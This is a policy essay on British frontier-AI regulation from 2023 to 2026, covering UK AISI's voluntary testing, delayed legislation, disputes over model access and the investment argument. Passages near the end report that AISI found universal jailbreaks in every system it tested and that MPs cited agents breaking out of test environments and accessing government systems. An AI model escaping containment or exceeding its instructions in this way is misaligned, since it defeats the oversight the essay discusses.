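Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, rejected Sunak's premise the same day. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called the idea that we do not understand AI "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research on how AI works and on its main social and ethical risks. He thought government should say how companies must design and use these systems to fit society's values, whereas Sunak proposed to react after the industry had decided what was possible.

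Mittelstadt's best evidence came from legal history. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive set rules for automated data processing long before systems like ChatGPT existed, and non-discrimination laws apply to employers whatever software they use. Legislators could write these laws without foreseeing the technology, as long as they knew what they wanted to protect.

Sunak could have accepted all of this. Britain already had data protection and equality law, and the white paper had left such harms to existing regulators. But his speech also covered models that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and there was much less research on those risks. Courts know how to recognise discrimination, but to ban "dangerous capabilities", someone would have to specify which capabilities, what level of each to prohibit, and how to measure them.

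Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who responded alongside Mittelstadt, doubted that thinking about long-term risks achieved much without data. He wanted independent researchers to study the dangerous behaviour of driverless taxis in San Francisco. His emphasis on data seems to support Sunak, but he thought "there may be a need for regulation" if the companies wouldn't share theirs.

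Mittelstadt's objection holds against Sunak's statement because Sunak spoke of AI in general. It does not rule out the narrower claim that ignorance could excuse a delay in regulating only the risks that nobody yet understood.

### Learning by compulsion

Tarassenko's remark leads to a more damaging objection. If governments lack information, the obvious remedy seems to be a regulator with the legal power to demand it.

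Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They argue that a limited understanding of the risks can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

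They list 15 such measures that governments could take, including protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to register frontier models, commission outside risk assessments and report serious incidents. By their count, Britain had only one of the 15 in February 2025, a government institute to study AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly treats weak evidence about a risk as grounds for independent assessments and incident reporting.

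Without a legal duty to produce it, some of the evidence may never exist. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that companies should avoid writing down the dangers of their products, because the documents may be used in court. If engineers follow that advice, testing institutes will have no such documents to request.

Medical regulators show how much a legal right to information can do. *Safe before sale* (2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, a month after UK AISI opened, drew on interviews with 20 experts to examine the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a possible template for overseeing foundation models. The FDA can inspect a drug company's data, processes and systems at will, and developers must prove to it that a product should be approved before they can sell it. The institute wanted AI regulators to make developers give notice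 of large training runs and document their models.

One could argue in Sunak's defence that information is useless to officials who cannot understand it. A reluctant company can answer a legal demand with thousands of pages and no help, while a willing one may show government testers what worries its own staff. This argument was serious in June 2023, when the department had one frontier researcher. It was weaker by November, when the taskforce had hired a respected team that could have understood whatever the companies sent. At most, the argument justifies building the team some months before passing the law.

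### Duties now, details later

A short law that leaves the detail to a regulator is the obvious answer to the white paper's worry about rigidity, and it might also let lawmakers regulate AI before they understand it. *Certified Safe* contains a detailed version. A company would need the regulator's authorisation before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list requirements for that model, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. Because the tests would not be in the law, officials could change them from one model to the next.

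For any technology whose risks are both serious and poorly understood, Parson similarly recommends controls that officials can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. He concedes that technical experts would then make decisions that elected politicians now make.

But this flexibility only shifts the need to understand frontier AI from Parliament to the regulator. *Certified Safe* identifies five main obstacles to its own scheme, including drawing up a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, thought drug-style approval worked best for particular applications of AI. For foundation models, it thought identifying all the possible harms beforehand might be intractable.

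In 2023, nobody could have met a legal duty to prove a model safe. UK AISI itself would not call any system safe. Such a law would have become a ban or a formality, depending on how strictly officials interpreted it. Governments could still reasonably have imposed narrower duties on developers, such as testing for specified dangers, protecting models from theft and reporting the test results to the government.

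### Medicines and aviation

The history of American drug law is a good test of the idea that governments should understand a problem before they legislate. By the early 1930s the FDA understood a great deal and had assembled an exhibit of dangerous and fraudulent products that were all legal, including a radium tonic that killed its users and an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman. But a bill to replace the old law then stalled in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the agency's official history.

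In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new drug, sulfanilamide, in a solvent closely related to antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company's laboratory had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

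This history counts against Sunak's case for understanding AI before regulating it. Congress made companies find out whether their new drugs were poisonous instead of waiting to learn this itself. Knowledge of existing harms had also not been enough to get a law passed until a disaster occurred. Congress then strengthened the rules with experience. The 1938 Act gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962, after the medicine thalidomide caused birth defects, amendments gave the FDA 180 days and required clinical trials to show that drugs were effective as well as safe.

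The analogy does not hold for testing. Chemists in 1937 knew how to test for poison, and a medical laboratory identified the solvent soon after the first deaths. Nobody in 2023 had an equivalent test for a frontier model. A drug has a stated use and a recommended dose, whereas a general-purpose model has neither. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the FDA's methods assess products in narrow contexts and might miss unexpected abilities. Recalls also differ, because inspectors could collect the remaining bottles of the elixir, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

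The United States regulated aviation before people had learned, from one disaster after another, how to make flying safe. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 created the country's first civil aviation regulator when the industry was still small. According to the FAA, today's regulator, the act was passed "at the urging of aviation industry leaders", who thought the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that opponents distrusted government interference or preferred to leave the matter to the states.

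The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, enforcing safety rules and investigating accidents. Officials did not have to know in advance why aircraft would crash, because the law gave them the authority to find out and change the rules.

But Americans had been flying for more than 20 years by 1926, while ChatGPT was less than a year old when Sunak spoke. Plane crashes are also hard to hide, and investigators can use what they learn from each one to understand the next. A language model that helps someone plan a cyberattack may leave no evidence that it did so. Governments can't rely on learning from accidents to manage the worst risks Sunak mentioned.

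Aviation also supports him on one point, that regulators need their own expertise and legal powers cannot replace it. The FAA gradually handed more certification work to manufacturers, until Boeing itself was certifying 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator with wide powers and no testers could likewise have ended up accepting whatever the companies told it.

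### How much understanding is enough?

Sunak never said what the government would have to learn before it was ready to legislate. No regulator of medicines or aircraft has ever met the standard of knowing "exactly what we're dealing with." Meeting it is even harder for AI because developers release new models every few months, so testers may finish with one just as its successor arrives.

Sunak's other answers that day were no clearer. City AM quoted him as saying that officials would be better placed to choose a response once they understood the risks, "if they manifest themselves". He had used nearly the same words in his speech that morning to make the opposite point, warning that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if the extreme risks did manifest themselves. Waiting for a risk to appear may be sensible with a biased chatbot, but it is a poor way to deal with a biological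 weapon.

Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, complained that the government had yet to offer concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models. Casper and colleagues worry more broadly that open-ended calls for evidence can delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying on tobacco told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries then used such appeals for decades to put off regulation. Casper and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a 2024 article by 17 researchers, who wanted strong evidence before any far-reaching AI policy. The article's four research milestones were so vague that existing reports had arguably already met them.

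The comparison with tobacco is unfair to Sunak in one important way, because cigarette makers wanted the evidence to stay uncertain, while he spent public money on finding it and published his officials' assessment of the risks. It would also be unfair to take "fully" or "exactly" literally in a politician's speech. He may only have meant that the government should know enough to avoid an obvious blunder.

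Even that looser standard needs specifics, and ministers could have said what would lead to a bill, such as a finding that a model gave an untrained person real help in making a pathogen, or a major developer's refusal to allow testing. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* contains a similar proposal, in which interim results from safety tests would be enough to change the standards before anyone had measured the exact size of the risk. With a commitment like that, Parliament could have checked whether the government's conditions for legislating had been met.

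Unless governments set a point at which they will regulate, they could wait indefinitely to understand frontier AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which evidence about new risks emerges slowly while the technology changes fast, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. British ministers wrote something similar in 2023.

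### Two bills that Parliament could have considered

How far ignorance counts against regulation depends on what the regulation would require. Imagine two bills before Parliament in November 2023.

One is a threshold bill, which sets a limit on computing power, requires every model trained with more than that to take a fixed set of tests, and writes the pass marks into the statute. To draft it well, officials would have to know how much computing power signals danger, which tests detect the danger, and what score is too high, and they knew none of this. The bill would also have become outdated, because developers have since made large gains by refining models after their main training and by letting them compute for longer on each answer. For this reason, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats rules tied only to the scale of training as likely to be incomplete.

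Genus and Stirling give a similar example from an older technology. The findings of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s came to determine a safe exposure limit that was wrong. Once a number is official, people tend to treat anything below it as safe, so Sunak was right about the threshold bill.

The other, a disclosure bill, would require companies that train the largest models to tell the government when they do so, share their safety test results, report serious incidents and let UK AISI examine each model before release. It would not set a safety standard for models to meet or give ministers power to stop a release. Officials would need to know who the developers were, and they already did, because they were negotiating with them for access. They would also need a secure way to hold trade secrets, as they would for voluntary testing.

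Even this bill needs a threshold for which models it covers, but a badly set threshold does less damage here. If it is too low, some companies fill in unnecessary forms, as Casper and colleagues point out. If it is too high, the government learns nothing. This happened with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, whose reporting duties covered no model that existed when *Certified Safe* appeared in August 2024. A minister with the power to revise the threshold each year could correct either mistake.

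Companies might still object that disclosure is the first step towards tougher rules. Casper and colleagues answer that tougher rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded people to adopt them. This answer may not reassure developers, but a government that says it is waiting for evidence has little basis for rejecting it.

The disclosure bill would have made UK AISI a regulator in a limited sense, because companies could no longer have refused it information. It would also have addressed the UK government's complaint that nobody outside the companies could verify their tests. Only one of the two reasons in Sunak's speech, the presumption in favour of innovation, is an argument against the bill.

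## Whether testing led to binding rules in Britain

British ministers had promised to understand frontier AI before legislating, and three years is long enough to check whether they kept that promise. If UK AISI was a first step towards regulation, its findings should by now have led to a law on frontier models, or at least a serious bill. If it was a substitute, ministers would have kept postponing the law while citing the testing as proof that they were acting.

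The reasons ministers gave for acting or delaying are as important for judging testing's effect as whether or when a bill appeared. A government that intends to legislate can run out of parliamentary time, and a law can follow a scandal that had little to do with the testers' work.

### Conditions for a law

On 6 February 2024, in its reply to the consultation on the white paper, the Conservative government first set out what would make it legislate. It accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once the risks were better understood. It would consider binding measures for the most capable general-purpose models if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and officials had identified targeted remedies. It would also need to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and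 to be confident that a law would not unduly dampen innovation or competition.

These conditions were more useful than Sunak's wish to know "exactly what we're dealing with", because outsiders could check whether some of them were met. For example, a leading developer's refusal to let the government test a model would count against relying on voluntary measures. But all the conditions had to be met at once, and ministers alone would decide whether they were. The condition about innovation also brought back Sunak's presumption against stifling innovation.

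The Ada Lovelace Institute credited ministers with strengthening an approach that had begun as light-touch, but it still described that approach as "all eyes, no hands". The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quoted the criticism in full, which was that the government could now spot and monitor AI risks but had not given itself the powers or resources to prevent them, or even to react effectively afterwards. The phrase referred to British policy as a whole, and it fits UK AISI especially well. Gilbert + Tobin thought Lord Holmes's private member's bill would supply the missing powers, since it provided for outside audits of AI businesses and for fines.

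### Labour's promise and its delays

Labour, then in opposition, said it would go further. In February 2024 its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said a Labour government would legally require companies to share their safety test data and to tell the government when they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability. This proposal was almost entirely about disclosure. The party's manifesto in June promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

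Labour won the election on 4 July 2024. In the King's Speech two weeks later, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but its list of bills did not include any such legislation. In November Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the law would come within the next year. He said it would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn UK AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

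The government introduced no such bill in 2025. The Guardian reported in February that ministers had delayed it, partly to align with the new Trump administration. In June the paper reported that the bill was at least another year away because Kyle wanted a broader one that also covered copyright.

When UK AISI changed its name in February 2025, Kyle said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Biased outputs had been among the harms the institute was founded to study. The change narrowed the institute's work but did not change its legal position.

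By November 2026 Britain still had no law of the kind Labour had promised. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

Up to the autumn of 2026, events fit the second prediction better. Two governments from different parties had each said that a law would come eventually, and neither had introduced one. The reported reasons for Labour's delay also fit that prediction, since they concerned American politics and copyright, and nobody seems to have said that the bill had to wait for UK AISI to finish learning.

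### What the testers learned in the meantime

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had learned a good deal about what AI models could do. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published that December, drew on tests of more than 30 models. Models completed about one in ten of the cybersecurity tasks that the institute rated at apprentice level in early 2024, and about half by late 2025. During 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which would normally require more than ten years' experience.

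In every system whose safeguards it tested, the institute found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. But jailbreaks were getting harder to find. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

These results do not measure real-world harm. A model that solves a prepared exercise may fail against a company actively defending itself, and an attacker may find a simpler method. Still, the results gave ministers a trend line for AI-assisted hacking, which they had only been able to list as a possible risk in March 2023.

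The institute also built a strong reputation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called it an internationally recognised centre of expertise. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that it has more than 100 technical specialists. The institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

Some of UK AISI's findings led to official advice. After it reported on the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on managing them, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*. The guidance covers topics such as how much freedom to give an agent and how to monitor it. It is useful to a hospital or bank that runs agents, but it is only advice for organisations that design and run these systems, and it does not require the developer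 of the underlying model to do anything.

### Access by consent

All of this testing depended on companies' consent. At Bletchley in 2023, leading developers had agreed in principle to let governments test their models early, and the British government later signed memoranda of understanding with several of them. Neither the agreement nor the memoranda gave UK AISI a legal right of access to models. For each new release, the company could decide whether to share the model, how long before launch to share it, and whether to give testers a version with some safeguards removed.

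If a company declined, the government could complain or threaten to legislate, but the threat became less convincing with each year without a bill.

Developers gave UK AISI uneven access to their models from the start. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Access improved later that year, when UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested models from two American companies before release, first Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They published their results but cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

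The arrangement came under more strain in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), it was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The news drew attention abroad, including in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), which linked it to wider worries about AI companies' openness.

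About two weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them. Stan quoted the explanation as "Because they're American companies". On the same day, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would reportedly not get the two companies' new models, making this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

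The Trump administration then dropped its request that developers not share new models with UK AISI before release, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access". He confirmed that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models.

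Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He named none from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the dispute, and did not say whether the evaluations had begun before release.

Voluntary access survived, but only after ministers lobbied for it, and a request from Washington had been enough to put it in doubt. After September 2026 it would have been hard to feel sure that all relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and ministers' loss of that confidence was one of the conditions set in February 2024.

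A statutory right to test would have helped with Mythos 5.1, assuming Anthropic wanted to sell the model in Britain, because refusing a test would have meant breaking the law. It would have helped less with the White House's request, because OpenAI and Anthropic might well have put their own government ahead of British law and launched later in Britain.

### The October 2026 package and the Cyber Bill

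Pressure for legal powers had been growing before the dispute over access. In early September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems, as *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported. On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

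Four days later the government announced a package of security measures. The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in its software. Pilot projects had already found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments. Officials would also plan for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions, and look at ways to check developers' claims about how they build and run their systems.

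Three years after the Bletchley summit, a British minister could still only ask developers to withhold AI systems whose risks they could not adequately control. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He also said, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

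One part of the package could become binding on companies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) noted that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 had carried the bill over into the new session. Narayan said ministers were considering how to strengthen the regime against AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, for instance through near-miss reporting.

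The bill already contained the kind of duty that frontier developers had escaped. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that regulated organisations would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious cyber incident and send a fuller report within 72. The duty would apply even if the incident had compromised a system's security but not yet interrupted the service.

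The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. Accounts differ on how far it would reach. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest aim, to let the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Ministers would consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, the rules they make under powers in an act.

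Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She wrote that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with sanctions for companies that did not comply. On her reading, if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier.

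Both descriptions could be accurate, because governments often take broad powers for a narrow purpose. On the broad reading, the clause would let the state compel information, set binding requirements and punish companies, which are three of a regulator's four powers. Smith did not mention the fourth, the power to stop a release.

The customer route would also leave much of the gap in the white paper open, because the clause would still regulate AI largely by its use. On Smith's description, the bill might not cover the developer of a model that was very good at hacking if no British hospital, utility or data centre used it.

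One of Smith's two objections was that the government had introduced the clause so late that a single Monday might be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. The complaint is fair, and the timing was odd, because ministers had spent three years explaining why they should not rush AI legislation and then introduced their first serious attempt near the end of another bill's passage.

She also objected that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and that regulatory friction already keeps some of them away. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law when those delays happened, so they are weak evidence of how much delay such a law would add.

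The clause was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that the bill would return to the Lords on 7 December. Even once the bill passes, developers' duties will depend on the secondary legislation.

By late 2026 Britain had begun to move from testing towards binding rules, which supports the first prediction. It is much less clear that testing caused the move. Narayan told Parliament that agents could increasingly act on their own and that AI-enabled cyberattacks threatened businesses and public bodies, and UK AISI had been measuring both abilities. But MPs also listed recent incidents in which agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and ministers had just had to fight to keep access to new models. The clause appeared within weeks of that fight, almost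 a year after the institute had published its figures on hacking. Such a short sequence of events is very weak evidence, but the order suggests that the incidents and refusals of access influenced ministers more than the test results did.

### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November, while the bill was still going through Parliament. The committee praised UK AISI but wrote that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that the institute would see new models before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act when the government's safety assessment of a model differed from the company's.

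The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Most of them correspond to one of the four powers of a regulator:

- **Information.** The government has no statutory power to get access to models. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, companies have no duty to report incidents, and whistleblowers lack protection.
- **Binding rules.** The law does not define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. It does not make developers produce evidence of safety before a release, or control how they train, contain and use models internally. Safeguards are also too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.
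- **Stopping a release.** The government cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
- **Liability.** People harmed by AI lack adequate means of redress. This is a matter for the courts more than for a regulator's fines, but it would also make carelessness expensive.

The gap on internal use shows how much the problem has changed since UK AISI opened. Its founders concentrated on testing models before public release. A developer can now use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so a test timed to the launch would come too late or not happen.

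A right to test AI models would warn ministers of problems earlier, but without the power to stop a release, they could only plead with the company. If they had that power but no right to test, they would have to rely on the company's own evidence when deciding whether to use it. British officials have neither, although the October clause might give them a limited right to test.

A power to stop a release would also have limits, however the law was written. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Ministers could stop a company from selling a model in Britain, but a hacker abroad could still use it against a British hospital. Chinese developers are also publishing more "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and a ban on those would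 be very hard to enforce.

For that reason the MPs proposed five measures rather than a single new law: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They thought Britain might need all five. Ministers had some sympathy with the international part. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that in October the government was preparing to call for international regulation.

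Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal answer to the ten gaps was not due until January 2027.

### Should UK AISI have the powers itself?

If Britain creates legal powers over frontier developers, UK AISI seems the obvious body to hold them. It has the staff, the tests and three years of experience with the models, and a new regulator would have to compete for the same few experts. Separating the people who understand a model from those who make decisions about it can also lead to bad decisions, as the US Federal Aviation Administration found after handing much of its certification work to Boeing.

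The argument against giving UK AISI regulatory powers is that its usefulness has depended on companies not fearing it. An engineer at an AI company may show a worrying early result to a research partner, but she will be more careful with an official who can fine her employer, and the company's lawyers may insist that she is. UK AISI might then receive all the information the law required but lose much of what companies had volunteered.

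The institute's staff might also change, because many of its researchers could earn far more in industry and joined to do research. Enforcement would bring formal procedures, appeals and litigation, and a scientist who expects to defend a result in court may avoid the exploratory work that finds new dangers. Companies would have reason to challenge the tests themselves, since a benchmark could decide whether a product reached the market.

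The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributed UK AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wanted to protect and strengthen both. But it also wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must decide which risks society should accept. This suggests that the institute would supply the evidence and another public authority would act on it.

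The events of 2026 weaken the argument from cooperation but do not refute it. Companies withheld models from an institute that had no power to punish them, so lacking that power does not guarantee access. Yet UK AISI did most of its best work with willing companies, and nobody knows how much of that work would have been possible if companies had been forced to take part.

Parliament could resolve much of the disagreement by giving different powers to different bodies, as in British aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence after a crash but does not assign blame or punish anyone. The Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. UK AISI could have a legal right to examine models before release, while a separate regulator decided whether to restrict them. The regulator would deal with any company that refused access, and the testers could keep working as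 researchers.

The comparison with air accident investigation fails in one important respect. British law protects what witnesses tell investigators, which encourages pilots and engineers to be candid, and the investigators can still publish what they learn in time to prevent the next crash. With a frontier model, the finding a regulator most needs, that the unreleased product is dangerous, is also the one the company would most like to keep private. Parliament could protect an engineer's remarks to UK AISI, but it could hardly forbid the institute to pass on the test result.

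## The fear of driving away investment

Sunak's presumption in favour of innovation came with a worry about money, that companies and investors would go elsewhere if Britain regulated AI before its competitors did. The argument has four steps:

1. Binding rules cost AI companies money and make investors less sure what a product will earn.
2. AI companies and their investors can choose between countries.
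3. A country that regulates before its rivals will therefore lose companies and capital to them.
4. A testing institute can reassure the public without that loss.

Ministers made most of this argument in the March 2023 white paper. Donelan wrote in her foreword that Brexit had left Britain free to choose rules that would make it "an AI superpower". She expected the government's approach to be "a strong incentive" for overseas AI businesses to set up in Britain, and warned that legislating too early could place "undue burdens on businesses". The government wanted Britain to become one of the best places in the world to found AI companies, and promised its innovators "a headstart in the global race".

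The last step came later, because the white paper had not planned a testing institute. In his October speech, Sunak said that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain more jobs and investment. On that view, UK AISI would help attract AI companies to Britain as well as spare the country the cost of regulation.

### Costs, relocation and missing products

A rule can do at least three kinds of economic damage, and they affect different companies, though people who make this argument tend to talk about investment as one thing.

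Small firms suffer most from compliance costs, because a start-up with 20 employees may need much the same legal advice as a company with 20,000. Ministers noted that the vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people, and that start-ups often cannot afford to both develop new products and comply with complicated rules.

Large developers can afford the legal costs, so governments worry instead that they will put their offices, researchers and data centres in another country. Whether moving helps a company depends on what the rule covers. A company can avoid a rule on training models by training them abroad, but a rule on selling models in Britain applies to any company that sells them there, wherever it is based.

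A developer may also stay where it is but delay a product in one country or never release it there. This need not eliminate any jobs at the developer, but the public goes without the product, and so do local firms that wanted to build on it.

Rules limited to a few frontier developers would barely affect small firms' compliance costs. If a developer had to spend $2 million to test a frontier model and report the results, that would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run. A small start-up, whose entire annual budget might be $2 million, would not have to pay this because it does not train models of that size. The rule could still affect it indirectly if the developer raised its prices or kept the model out of Britain. The very few start-ups that hoped to train frontier models themselves would have more reason to worry.

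### What Europe's privacy law did to start-ups

The best evidence for the investment argument comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It gave people rights over their personal data and exposed companies to fines of up to 4% of their global revenue.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared how investment in young technology companies changed in the EU and in the United States, using two databases of deals from January 2014 to April 2019. The comparison largely removes the effect of any worldwide boom or slump, which would have affected both places. After the GDPR, the EU had 26.1% fewer monthly deals relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European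 Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

That effect is large, but it is relative. If an investor dropped a German start-up and backed an American one instead, the gap between Europe and the United States grew by two deals, although Europe lost only one. The effect was also greatest in the first six months, and only some of it lasted through the next six. Part of the cause may have been uncertainty about how authorities in 28 countries would enforce a new law, and that uncertainty could fade as companies learned what the authorities wanted.

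*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that do not. This helps to separate the GDPR's effect from anything else affecting European start-ups in general. In the data-heavy European industries, the paper found a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that had American investors but no EU ones. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to invest alone. Losing a lead investor could hurt a start-up beyond the lost money, because the lead usually does the most to assess the company and organise its funding.

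These studies support the first three steps of the argument when it is applied to a broad law, but they are much weaker evidence about a narrow one. The GDPR applied to almost any firm that handled Europeans' personal data, and Jia and his colleagues found the largest effects among young ventures, early-stage deals and businesses built on data. For ventures up to three years old, the relative fall was 30.3%. A law for frontier developers would have exempted nearly all of these companies. The studies also don't show what Britain could gain by regulating less than its neighbours, because it was an EU member in 2018 and applied the GDPR too.

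### Early evidence on AI rules

Research on AI rules is newer and less reliable. The *AI Act Impact Survey*, published in December 2022, asked European start-ups about the draft law. Half feared that it would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% said they would consider giving up AI or moving out of the EU, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Nine of the 15 venture capital firms that answered expected to concentrate on low-risk AI.

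The start-ups had a reason to sound worried, because the organisers shared the results with members of the European Parliament. Saying they would "consider" moving also did not commit them to anything. The French trade site ActuIA reported that only 65% of the 113 start-ups were familiar with the law before the survey, so about a third were reacting to rules they had just learned about.

A later survey provides better evidence because it asked small companies what they had already done. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that about a third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had made no such changes. But the companies mostly blamed data handling and safety checks, which older laws also govern.

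Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from a different kind of data in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*. They compared patent applications before and after three EU measures, including the GDPR and the AI Act. Applications for core AI technology grew by 97.9% in the EU and by 78.6% in the United States. The EU spends a smaller share of its income on research and development than the United States does, and they attributed only about 2% of that gap to stricter regulation. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending each explained between 34% and 51% (the causes overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%).

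Their evidence on AI is too weak to support their conclusion that EU regulation did not suppress innovation. They date the AI Act's effect from April 2021, when the European Commission proposed it, and 2021 is the only year in their AI comparison that counts as after the proposal. Much of the research behind that year's patents must have begun earlier. Their research spending data stop in 2023, before the Act became law, and they measure strictness with a general index of product market regulation.

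Patents are also a poor measure of investment. A start-up that fails to raise money may never file one, and growth in applications from large companies can hide the missing filings. The GDPR may well have cost young firms a lot of funding while Europe's total inventive output kept growing.

### Comparing Britain with the EU

Even a clear British lead over the EU in AI investment since 2023 would be weak evidence that the British strategy worked, because Britain was ahead before the two approaches diverged. The UK government claimed in the white paper that the country already had a third of Europe's AI companies, twice as many as any other European country.

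America's lead over the EU in AI investment also began before the EU's AI rules. Between 2013 and 2024, private AI investment was more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the EU, according to the start-up news site TechRound. The AI Act took effect only in August 2024, so it cannot have caused most of that gap, although some investors may have reacted to the proposal.

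Annual totals depend heavily on a few very large deals. In 2025, IT infrastructure received about 65% of European AI venture capital, but only 28% of the total for the EU's 27 members, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). One combination of investor and country accounted for most of that 65%. Deals of this size made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. A single data centre project could therefore make either side appear to be ahead in a given year.

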